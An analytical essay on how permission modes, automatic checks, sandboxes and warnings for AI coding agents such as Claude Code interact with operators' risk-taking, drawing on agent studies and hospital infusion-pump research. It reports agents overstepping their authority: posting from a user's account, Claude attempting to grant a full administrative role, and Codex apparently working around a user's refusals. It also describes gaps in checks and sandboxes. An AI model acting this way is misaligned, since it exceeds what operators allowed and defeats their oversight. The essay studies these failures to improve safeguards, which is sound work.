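Planted commands and artificial requests can't show how much harm occurs in ordinary work, so Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session, from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

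Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is better evidence about real work than the tester study, but auto mode was still optional, so users had chosen their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous tasks. For example, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and verifies each action himself when he works on production infrastructure, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm than auto mode sessions even if the automatic check is no better than manual approval.

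Other differences could hide part of the check's benefit. People who choose manual approval may be more cautious in general, which would make their sessions safer. Auto mode sessions may also contain more actions, so each session has more chances to go wrong.

The flagging alone could create a gap. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, 63 in each contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all of those. Suppose the systems also flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because a blocked command looks suspicious, so that they flag 2,600 auto mode sessions in total but only 1,000 manual ones. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, although the two modes are equally dangerous. If the systems instead flag harmless manual sessions more readily, the published gap is too small.

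Total harm also depends on the number of sessions. At a rate of 6.3%, 1,000 flagged manual sessions would include 63 with serious harm. If auto mode encouraged people to do so much more that there were 3,000 flagged sessions, 72 would involve serious harm at a rate of 2.4%, even though that rate is less than half the manual one.

Finally, Anthropic counted only harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A developer who feels protected may take more risk by explicitly requesting a live migration. If it destroys records, the damage might not count because the developer requested the migration. The comparison could therefore miss some of the harm that risk compensation would cause.

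### Has exposure risen?

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure isn't comparable to the break-even factor of 7.9, because auto mode removes most prompts, so the time between interruptions would grow even if people gave the agent the same work. For example, a 90-minute job that used to stop every ten minutes might now run without stopping, a ninefold increase with no change in exposure.

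Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). If their exposure had also risen by 25%, they would have lost about 4% of the check's benefit at the 11% miss rate, 6% at the 17% rate, and all of it at the stress test's 81% rate.

But the number of pull requests doesn't measure how much was at stake, because a pull request can correct a spelling mistake or rewrite the payment system. The count also leaves out work that an agent does directly on a running system, such as the live migration. And people who were already more productive may have adopted auto mode first, in which case the check did not cause the whole difference.

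What customers told Vorwerck is more informative about their choice of tasks. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four sessions in parallel. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. He said only auto mode makes this kind of work possible. Working this way increases exposure to risk, but the reason may be convenience, since he doesn't have to stay up approving prompts.

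Zhou still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Like Kunsman, both hold back some of the work where a mistake would be most serious or most visible to others. This suggests that riskier tasks have not yet canceled much of the check's benefit, at least for these three. Their exposure could jump if they came to trust the check enough to hand over this work too. Anthropic presumably picked satisfied customers with sensible habits for the article, so other users may hold back less.

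### How often agents exceed their authority

How much danger reaches the check also depends on the agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do things their users have not authorised. They collected 44 real cases and built 286 tasks from them. In one case, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but the agent also posts a reply from the user's account. The researchers ran every task with four models in three agent programs, at two levels of reasoning effort.

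Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, program and effort, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

These figures don't describe ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures, added pressure to overstep, and deliberately left the forbidden action possible. The tasks also had a five-minute limit. On the other hand, the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

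The study's most useful result on risk compensation comes from 91 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy in only one of the tasks. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would cause direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. If agents are hardly more careful when the stakes are higher, an operator who moves from test data to live data can't rely on the agent to compensate for the added risk.

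Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This matters because auto mode also nudges the agent to ask fewer clarifying questions. The difference may come from the tasks themselves, since some may make the limits more obvious and so prompt more questions. But if asking caused the difference and agents stopped asking altogether, the overall rate would rise from 19.2% to about 21.6%, which is one eighth more unauthorised actions, even if the operator's tasks stayed the same. That increase is far too small to cancel the check's advantage on the planted commands, but more than enough to cancel it on the ambiguous requests.

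## Which limits hold when operators want more autonomy?

When operators hand over riskier work, a limit protects them best if it becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Suppose a failed migration of the shop's live database does 100 times as much damage as a failed test migration. If an automatic check misses 11% of dangerous actions on both databases, moving one job from test to live multiplies its expected harm by 100. To keep the expected harm the same, the check would have to miss only 0.11% of dangerous actions on the live database. That would be difficult, but with a miss rate of 1%, expected harm would increase only about ninefold.

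### Limits on sessions and limits on actions

Most permission modes apply one level of protection to a whole session. In bypass mode, an agent can run a test migration or a live one without approval, and in Manual mode the developer approves either with the same keystroke. The live migration is riskier but gets no extra protection unless the developer reads its prompt more carefully.

Auto mode also covers a whole session, but what it blocks depends on the consequences of each action. When the developer moves to the live database, the check blocks migrations that it would have allowed on the test copy. The developer can approve a live migration by naming it, but according to Anthropic's documentation, that approval normally covers one action. Each later live migration then needs its own approval, unless the developer has granted a standing one.

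Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked it. A session-wide setting that allowed changes to access rights would have permitted both the read-only role and the administrative one. Anthropic chose this example to illustrate a success, so it shows how such a limit can work but not how often it does.

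*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that the limit should depend mainly on whether an action can be undone, because that determines whether a mistake can be fixed. The agent would need to be more confident about what the developer wants before deleting an old address column than before adding a new one. Reading a private email would also count as irreversible, because the agent's owner can't unsee it.

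Such limits depend on software that correctly recognises an action's consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete things. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of other tools that were needlessly interrupted from 4% to 7%. Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so the error rate might be lower in ordinary use. The program also judged each tool only by its description, so it could not tell a harmless use of a database tool from a dangerous one.

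One mode can also weaken another. Plan mode normally stops Claude Code from editing the source files until the developer approves a plan. But if the developer has made bypass mode available in a terminal session, Claude Code doesn't block those edits. The agent still gets the instruction to plan without editing, but nothing stops it if it tries to edit a file. A developer who chose plan mode for extra safety before a live migration could easily miss this.

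### What happens when people write their own rules?

People might set better limits themselves, since they know which consequences they care about. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for and included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

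The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and sending ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. All three groups saw the same plain description of each action.

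| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of the seven extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimated that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the required actions, so the groups that blocked more didn't do so by refusing everything.

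Nineteen of the 35 people who wrote rules joined after random assignment had ended, when Yan was recruiting only for that group, so they could have differed from the others. They don't explain the result, because the gaps were slightly larger among the 94 randomly assigned people, at 25 and 19 points.

The main weakness was that participants rarely used their rules to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the 245 extra actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let through only 15. So participants had approved about nine out of ten of the extra actions that went ahead when prompted.

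When prompted about an extra action, people with their own rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people asked about every action and 46% for people with automated review. Approval fatigue doesn't explain the higher rate, because people with their own rules saw far fewer prompts than those asked about every action and about as many as those with automated review.

Part of the gap arises because people who wrote "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, so many likely refusals weren't counted. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if we count every "never" as a refusal, 19 of the 35 people who wrote their own rules let the assistant read private messages (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 who had to approve each action (35%).

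People may have felt protected by the rules they had written and taken less care with the prompts, as in risk compensation. But they did not report feeling reliably more in control than the other groups. Yan's experiment cannot identify the cause, and because everyone supervised the same day, it cannot show whether writing rules would lead people to hand over riskier tasks.

Nothing real was at stake either. Some approvals were also sensible, because an assistant can go beyond its task in a way its user welcomes. For example, in the group with rules, everyone who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, although nobody had asked for the call.

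Still, an "ask" rule did not give much more protection when more was at stake. People with such rules approved the permanent deletion 59% of the time, almost as often as they approved $12 of travel insurance (61%), and they approved reading private messages 74% of the time. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked no required action, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". If all 35 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of the extra actions, about the same as with automated review. They could not have known this when they wrote the rules, which may be why so many chose "ask".

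### Defaults and settings that expire

A default mainly affects people who don't choose a setting for themselves. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. But when Anthropic changed the default for its subscribers, Claude Code kept any setting a user had already chosen unless they agreed to switch. Operators who want more autonomy are the most likely to have changed their settings, so a default probably has the least effect on the people most likely to take on riskier work.

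Users also accumulate small permissions. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The share with a standing rule that allows some shell commands was rising by about one percentage point a week. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, but Claude Code restores them when the user leaves auto mode. A developer who switches from auto mode to Manual mode to be careful with a live migration may therefore find that the agent can run Python without asking.

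Defaults are better at stopping other people from loosening an operator's settings. A project folder can contain its own settings file, but Claude Code ignores any instruction in that file to start in auto mode or bypass mode, so downloading a stranger's code doesn't switch the operator into either mode.

Expiry would help the developer who forgets to turn off bypass mode. Suppose they turn it on at 9 a.m., and an urgent request to fix the live orders arrives at a random time between then and 5 p.m. Without an expiry, bypass mode will still be on when the request arrives. If it expires after an hour, the chance that it is still on falls to one in eight. If it ends whenever the agent connects to a different database, it won't carry over to the live orders.

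Only that last version changes with the stakes. It also gives a determined developer a moment to reconsider, but they can still turn bypass mode on again, just as drivers can switch off a speed limiter on every trip.

Claude Code already limits some permissions to a single use. When a sandboxed command needs the network, an approved list of sites applies only to that command. Bypass mode is less restricted, because a user can make it the default for every new session, and it then never expires.

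### Should an agent learn when to ask?

An agent could ask less often by learning from the operator's past decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that learns guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback, then adjusts when a coding agent asks for input. This could remove many pointless prompts, such as repeated requests to run the same harmless test.

An approval may not reflect what the operator wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that people also approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a system stops asking about a kind of command after five approvals in a row, it could start allowing a dangerous command because of approvals from someone who was hardly reading. Anthropic's paid testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. An operator who approved at that rate, with each decision independent of the last, would approve five in a row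 48% of the time. At the 95% rate that testers reached after 50 or more prompts, the chance would be 77%.

Even careful approvals may not apply to riskier work. A developer who has approved a hundred migrations of the test database probably doesn't want prompts there, but may still want them for the live database. A safer system would extend a learned permission only to actions with similar or lower stakes.

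The system could also ask the operator to confirm what it has learned. Yan suggests that after the operator repeatedly approves messages to one recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. This would at least make the operator decide once, although someone tired of prompts might also accept the proposal without reading it.

### Limits the operator cannot lift

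Operators cannot remove some limits, such as an administrator's ban on an action. If the administrator disables auto mode, current versions of Claude Code also end it in sessions already running, whereas older versions let it continue until the session closed. A request in the conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've checked", is much weaker, because the automatic check can lose it when the software shortens a long conversation.

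An administrator's cap is a good defence against risk compensation because it removes what Hedlund called control. It may also reduce moral hazard, since the administrator is less likely to have a deadline that depends on the migration and more likely to hear from other teams if the migration fails. But a cap works well only if the administrator understands the work it restricts. A ban on all database changes would also stop harmless test migrations, which would give developers good reason to look for a way round it.

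Anthropic also lists actions that auto mode's check should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site. These limits pass the test of getting stricter as the stakes rise, because they apply to the most harmful actions however the user words the request. However, a user who still wants such an action must either run the command personally or leave auto mode. If they switch to bypass mode, they lose the check on everything else the agent does in that session. Allowing only that action, perhaps with a second person's approval, would remove much less protection.

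A ban on one command may not stop an agent from reaching the same result another way. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner thought it had found a way around the refusals. Agents often should look for an alternative when they can't do something, but a developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file probably doesn't want it to get the password elsewhere either.

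Sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do instead of checking each action. If the sandbox contains only the test database, the developer can give the agent twice as many jobs or much vaguer instructions, and the worst outcome is still losing that database. The live orders are at risk only if the developer deliberately gives the agent a way to reach them, but once the live password is inside, the sandbox does little to protect the orders.

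Sandboxes also have gaps. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't stop commands from deleting the agent's working folder. By default, the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval. A stricter setting turns these retries off.

People may also be less careful inside a sandbox. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, three of whom paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment. This is sensible if the environment contains nothing valuable, but the habit could cause harm if they kept it after connecting the agent to real systems.

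### Soft and hard limits in hospitals

Hospitals have long used both limits that users can override and limits that they can't. A smart infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate, compares the dose a nurse enters with limits chosen by the hospital. If the dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. If it exceeds the higher hard limit, the nurse must change the dose or stop using the pump's safety software. The protection therefore increases with the danger, as we want it to for an AI agent.

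*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions from 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of the soft-limit warnings. Many patients need unusual doses, and the data do not show which warnings were justified, so the override rate does not show that staff were careless.

Hard limits accounted for 68% of what Souza and colleagues call "good catches", warnings that led to a change. But the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, so the figure is weak evidence of how many errors the limits prevented. They also work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

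Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied pumps in an intensive care unit for newborns over three years. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts to give too high a dose, in some cases many times the maximum. The researchers examined 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be genuine discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have entered a high dose to fill the tubing faster when a patient needed the drug urgently.

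The nurses overrode 79% of the soft limit's warnings about high doses. But the other 21% led them to cancel or change 2,093 infusions, 13 times as many as the hard limits stopped. These errors were presumably smaller on average, and some nurses may have cancelled an infusion only to restart it without the safety software. Still, a warning that people usually override can be useful if it takes little effort to deal with and sometimes makes them notice a mistake.

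Pumps also have something like a bypass, called "basic mode", in which the nurse enters everything by hand and the pump applies no dose limits. Nurses in the newborn unit used it for 13% of infusions, partly because the pump's list of approved fluids lacked many they needed. Across the institutions studied by Souza and colleagues, basic mode accounted for only 3.9% of infusions, but for 27% at the site that used it most. The newborn unit's hospital could reduce its use of basic mode by adding the missing fluids, whereas stricter limits could drive more nurses to it.

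Workarounds can appear even without hard limits. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes early smart pumps that had only soft alerts and could not give a single large dose when a patient needed one. Nurses often overrode the alerts and worked around the pumps' restrictions, sometimes in potentially dangerous ways.

### A drug alert that worked too well

In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop on doctors' prescriptions (described in Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, 2011). Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals took part. For half of them, an alert in the prescribing system blocked any order that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin more likely to bleed. For the other half, a pharmacist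 phoned to warn about the risk, as was already standard practice.

Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

The block greatly changed prescribing. After 57% of the alerts, the clinician did not try to order the drug again within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of similar cases in the other group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but a difference remained at the end.

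However, four patients did not get treatment they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that these lapses could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the lapses serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from half of the clinicians.

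We can't tell from the trial whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers did not measure how many bleeds it prevented. The trial does show that a block can change behaviour as intended and still fail people it should protect. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends using hard alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is prescribing a pregnant patient isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects.

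### The cost of stopping an agent

A hard limit on an AI agent can also do harm by stopping necessary work. In the main example from *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the renter's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, but the renter loses the deposit. According to the paper, the system should have let the renter choose which loss to accept. Similarly, a check that stops a live migration halfway may leave the shop with half its addresses in the old format and half in the new one.

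Operators may also switch to bypass mode if hard limits interrupt them too often. Suppose a company replaces a check that misses 11% of the danger with a stricter one that misses 2%. The stricter check blocks more useful work, so some operators switch it off, and nothing then stops the danger they are responsible for. If those operators were responsible for 9.2% of the danger, the total harm would be the same as before. If they were responsible for more, the total harm would rise.

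We don't know how many operators would switch, but some already do when prompts annoy them. Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one block, so engineers apparently tolerate some blocks if they are rare enough.

An administrator can disable bypass mode, which removes the easiest way around the check. But the developer may then run the dangerous command by hand or use an agent that the company doesn't control. The Philadelphia trial is a reason to add a fast way to get an exception, but that may not be enough, because patients in the trial went without drugs even though a phone call to the pharmacy was available throughout. A company could test whether its exception process is enough by measuring how long developers wait for an exception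 and how often they give up.

This is a reason to reserve hard limits for a few actions that would be disastrous and are almost never necessary, such as publishing customers' passwords. A live migration is dangerous, but the shop sometimes needs one, so a better limit would require explicit approval for that migration and leave the check on for the rest of the session.

### Does easy undo make people careless?

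An undo option could reduce the need for hard limits by making mistakes easy to repair. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes that every permission with a real-world effect should include instructions for reversing that effect, so that another company's agent could also reverse it. Yan suggests that for reversible actions, an agent could show a short countdown and then proceed unless the user cancels. Claude Code also uses a countdown for the most dangerous deletions, but it refuses the command if nobody answers. A sensible rule would combine the two, so that when the operator doesn't respond, the agent proceeds only if the operator can undo the action.

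But easy recovery may also encourage the carelessness that *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* warns about, mainly among the companies that build agents. Asking users to confirm actions annoys them, so a company whose agent can easily undo mistakes may let it act when it is less sure of what the user wants. The agent would then guess more often. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis and still presents recovery as necessary.

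Mistakes matter less when people can reverse them. In the earlier model, the agent botches one job in ten, each repair takes 40 hours, and the developer hands over six jobs a month, so the expected harm is 24 hours a month. Suppose undo cuts each repair to five hours. The developer then hands over 9.5 jobs, but the expected harm falls to less than five hours. If the agent becomes careless and botches two jobs in ten, the developer hands over nine jobs and the expected harm is still only nine hours. The expected harm would return to 24 hours only if the agent botched eight jobs in ten, at which point the developer would hand over six.

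This reply is much weaker if undo can't repair every mistake. Suppose one mistake in ten is permanent, such as an email that sends a customer's address to a stranger, and does the equivalent of 40 hours of harm with or without undo. If the agent again becomes twice as error-prone, the developer hands over 8.3 jobs and total harm falls from 24 hours to about 14. Undo would look like a success by that total, but the permanent part of the harm would nearly triple, from 2.4 hours to 6.6, and much of it might fall on customers.

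Recovery can also introduce errors. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* cites research showing that an agent may make a slightly different request when it repeats a step after a restore. If the step was a refund, for example, the payment system might treat the second request as new and pay the customer twice.

A company could test whether undo makes people careless by giving it to a random half of its users and recording the jobs they hand over, with reversible and permanent mistakes counted separately. If only reversible mistakes increased, and they stayed easy to repair, that would support the reply. More permanent mistakes per job would suggest that people had also become careless with actions that undo can't repair. If operators handed over more jobs with permanent consequences, that would be a sign of risk compensation.

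This experiment would miss carelessness by the agent's makers, because both halves would use the same agent. Researchers could detect it by comparing how often agents ask for confirmation before and after their makers add an undo feature. If the agents ask less often only about reversible changes, the makers are using undo sensibly. If they also ask less often about sending emails or making payments, the paper's warning is probably right.

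## What should operators see before they hand over a riskier task?

Requiring approval for every live migration protects the shop only if the developer can tell what they are approving. The developer's existing beliefs about the agent's protection also affect which jobs they hand over.

### Should operators know how well they are protected?

Suppose an agent's menu has an option labelled "Protected", which turns on an automatic check. The check cuts the expected harm from each database job from four hours to two, but the label doesn't say so. The earlier model gives these results for three different beliefs about the check:

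| What the developer believes | Jobs handed over | Expected harm (hours) | Hours saved minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no check | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| The check stops half the harm, which is true | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| The check stops 90% of the harm | 9.6 | 19.2 | 30.7 |

Hiding the check leads to the least harm, and an accurate description leads to the largest net saving. A label that overstates the check leads to the most harm, and the developer gains less from it than from an accurate description. If most of the harm falls on customers, there is a case for hiding the check, supported by Evans's finding that road users don't respond to safety changes they can't see.

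But a hidden check still changes what the developer sees. As with the stronger sunscreen, people can take more risks when they see no problems, and a developer who trusts the agent because of its clean record might use it somewhere that has no check.

Hiding the check also misleads the person who is responsible for the result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that people who delegate to an agent need either an accurate idea of how well it performs or a source that explains this in terms they understand. A developer who doesn't know about the check has neither. A company can reasonably leave a small improvement out of its advertising, but it should answer truthfully when a developer asks what protects the live database.

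It's less clear how much a label alone changes behaviour. Labelling sunscreen "high protection" made no significant difference to how long people sunbathed. Operators probably know less about automatic checks than holidaymakers know about sunscreen, so they may rely on the label more. A name such as "Approve for me", which Codex uses, describes what the setting does without promising safety.

More information can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display to help people find mistakes in an agent's work and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. Those who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the ordinary display. The sample was small, but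 a company that measured only users' confidence would have considered this display a success.

### Stating the risk that remains

Operators can't judge how risky the next migration is from a company's claim that its check stops 89% of dangerous commands. They also need to know how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If it does so in one of every 50 live migrations, and the check misses 11% of those attempts, about one migration in 450 will go wrong. If the request is vague and the check misses 81%, as it did in the test of ambiguous requests, about one in 60 will. Neither figure includes ordinary bugs in migrations that the operator has authorised.

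A useful statement of residual risk would describe the specific task, including what the developer could lose. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether the operator could recover from an action.

The closest evidence on how such statements affect behaviour comes from mobile payments. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found in laboratory experiments that fraud warnings made people take longer over a payment, especially when the risk was medium. This suggests that a warning most affects undecided people, though taking longer doesn't necessarily mean deciding better.

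The software will often have no good estimate of the risk. It should then display a message that it has no record of how often such migrations fail, because a reassuring number from a different kind of test could mislead the developer more than having no number.

### Showing what an action will change

Many permission prompts show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

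A task may also be dangerous because of something the agent did earlier. Suppose the agent moves the only complete copy of the addresses to a table called "addresses_old", then asks an hour later to delete that table. The request looks like routine cleanup to an operator who doesn't know about the move.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompts on problems of this kind, with 80 volunteers split equally among them. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had put the raw invoices in the file it asked to send.

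| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

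Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of adding the consequence statement is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The statement also didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, as people approved seven of 30 such requests whether they had the log or the statement.

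In ordinary work, far fewer than half of requests are dangerous, so people would probably read less carefully. They would also have less patience. Answering 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes at 33 seconds each, so this kind of prompt makes more sense for a few live migrations than for every test command.

The statements in this experiment were always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them flagged only 107 of 120 violations. If people approved 24.2% of the flagged violations and all 13 that were missed, they would approve about 32% in total, the same as with the log. Previews that miss consequences could therefore lose their advantage over the log, because they make those requests look harmless. In six of the 13 missed cases, the software reported that it lacked the evidence to decide, which a prompt could show.

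People may also skip a preview. Participants in *Foresee* (2026), a study of generated previews of the later steps in a task, valued the previews without necessarily opening them. The approval screen should therefore show the main consequence and put only the supporting details behind a click.

### Reviewing a whole plan

An operator can review one plan instead of dozens of commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they engage with them, but the rejection rate doesn't show whether they reject the right ones.

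*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5. The agent planned and then carried out six simulated tasks, such as repaying a credit card and setting an alarm. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action as the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither.

The three riskiest tasks all began with flawed plans. Of the people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted them, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit the plans didn't significantly improve people's judgement of which ones to trust. He and colleagues think the plans' clear, logical structure made them look correct.

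Editing improved some plans and damaged others. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But the plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and letting people edit it reduced the success rate from about 92% to 79%.

Correcting the agent as it worked was more useful for planning a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. About 22% of people who could correct its actions succeeded on this task, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, however, the four groups had similar success rates, between 47% and 56%.

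Taking part also increased people's workload and made them less confident in the plan or its execution. This is some evidence that reviewing a plan doesn't make people feel safer, but the participants couldn't choose their tasks, so the experiment can't show whether review leads people to hand over riskier work. It also can't show whether people review plans more carefully when the stakes are higher, because every high-risk task had a flawed plan and every low-risk task had a correct one. Current agents are much better than GPT-3.5 and probably make fewer planning mistakes, but people may then be less likely to look for the ones that remain.

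Even a good plan protects the shop only if the agent follows it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent did a task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 6,623, of which 11.5% involved departing from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. People are more likely to post about memorable failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents abandon plans. But such departures are a problem for developers who treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, a habit that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes.

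One solution is to review the result as well. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. For a live migration, a review afterwards may be too late. The agent could first run the migration on a private copy of the live database, and the developer could review the changes there. Mittal and colleagues also recommend dry runs for consequential tasks.

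### Why people stop noticing warnings

People quickly pay less attention to a repeated warning. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures.

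People can sometimes sensibly skip rereading a prompt they remember, but this becomes dangerous when the prompt for the live database looks just like the one for the test database.

Changing a warning's appearance can slow the rate at which people stop paying attention to it. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in which students installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. Some apps asked for dangerous permissions, such as deleting the user's photos, and the researchers had told the students to reject those apps. Students whose warnings always looked the same followed this instruction much less as the weeks went by. Students whose warnings kept changing also followed it less over time, but the decline was slower, and most still followed it at the end.

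Timing also affects whether people heed a security message. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) studied messages that interrupt people during another task. The Register (2016) quotes its finding that brain activity fell substantially when people had to handle the message and the task at once, and that larger falls predicted more disregard for the message. This didn't happen when the message came immediately after the task. Schneier reports in *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings* that up to 90% of users disregarded badly timed messages.

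An agent's prompts often come at a bad time, because the operator has started something else while the agent works. The agent could finish its rehearsal and hold the prompt until the operator returns. A 25-minute wait would be annoying for a test command but would matter little for a live migration that could destroy the shop's orders.

A new colour or better timing doesn't help people understand a command, though. People can also learn to satisfy a reminder without paying attention, as Tesla drivers did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking operators a question before an important approval, such as what evidence would change their mind. This might work the first few times, but a busy developer could soon start pasting the same answer each time.

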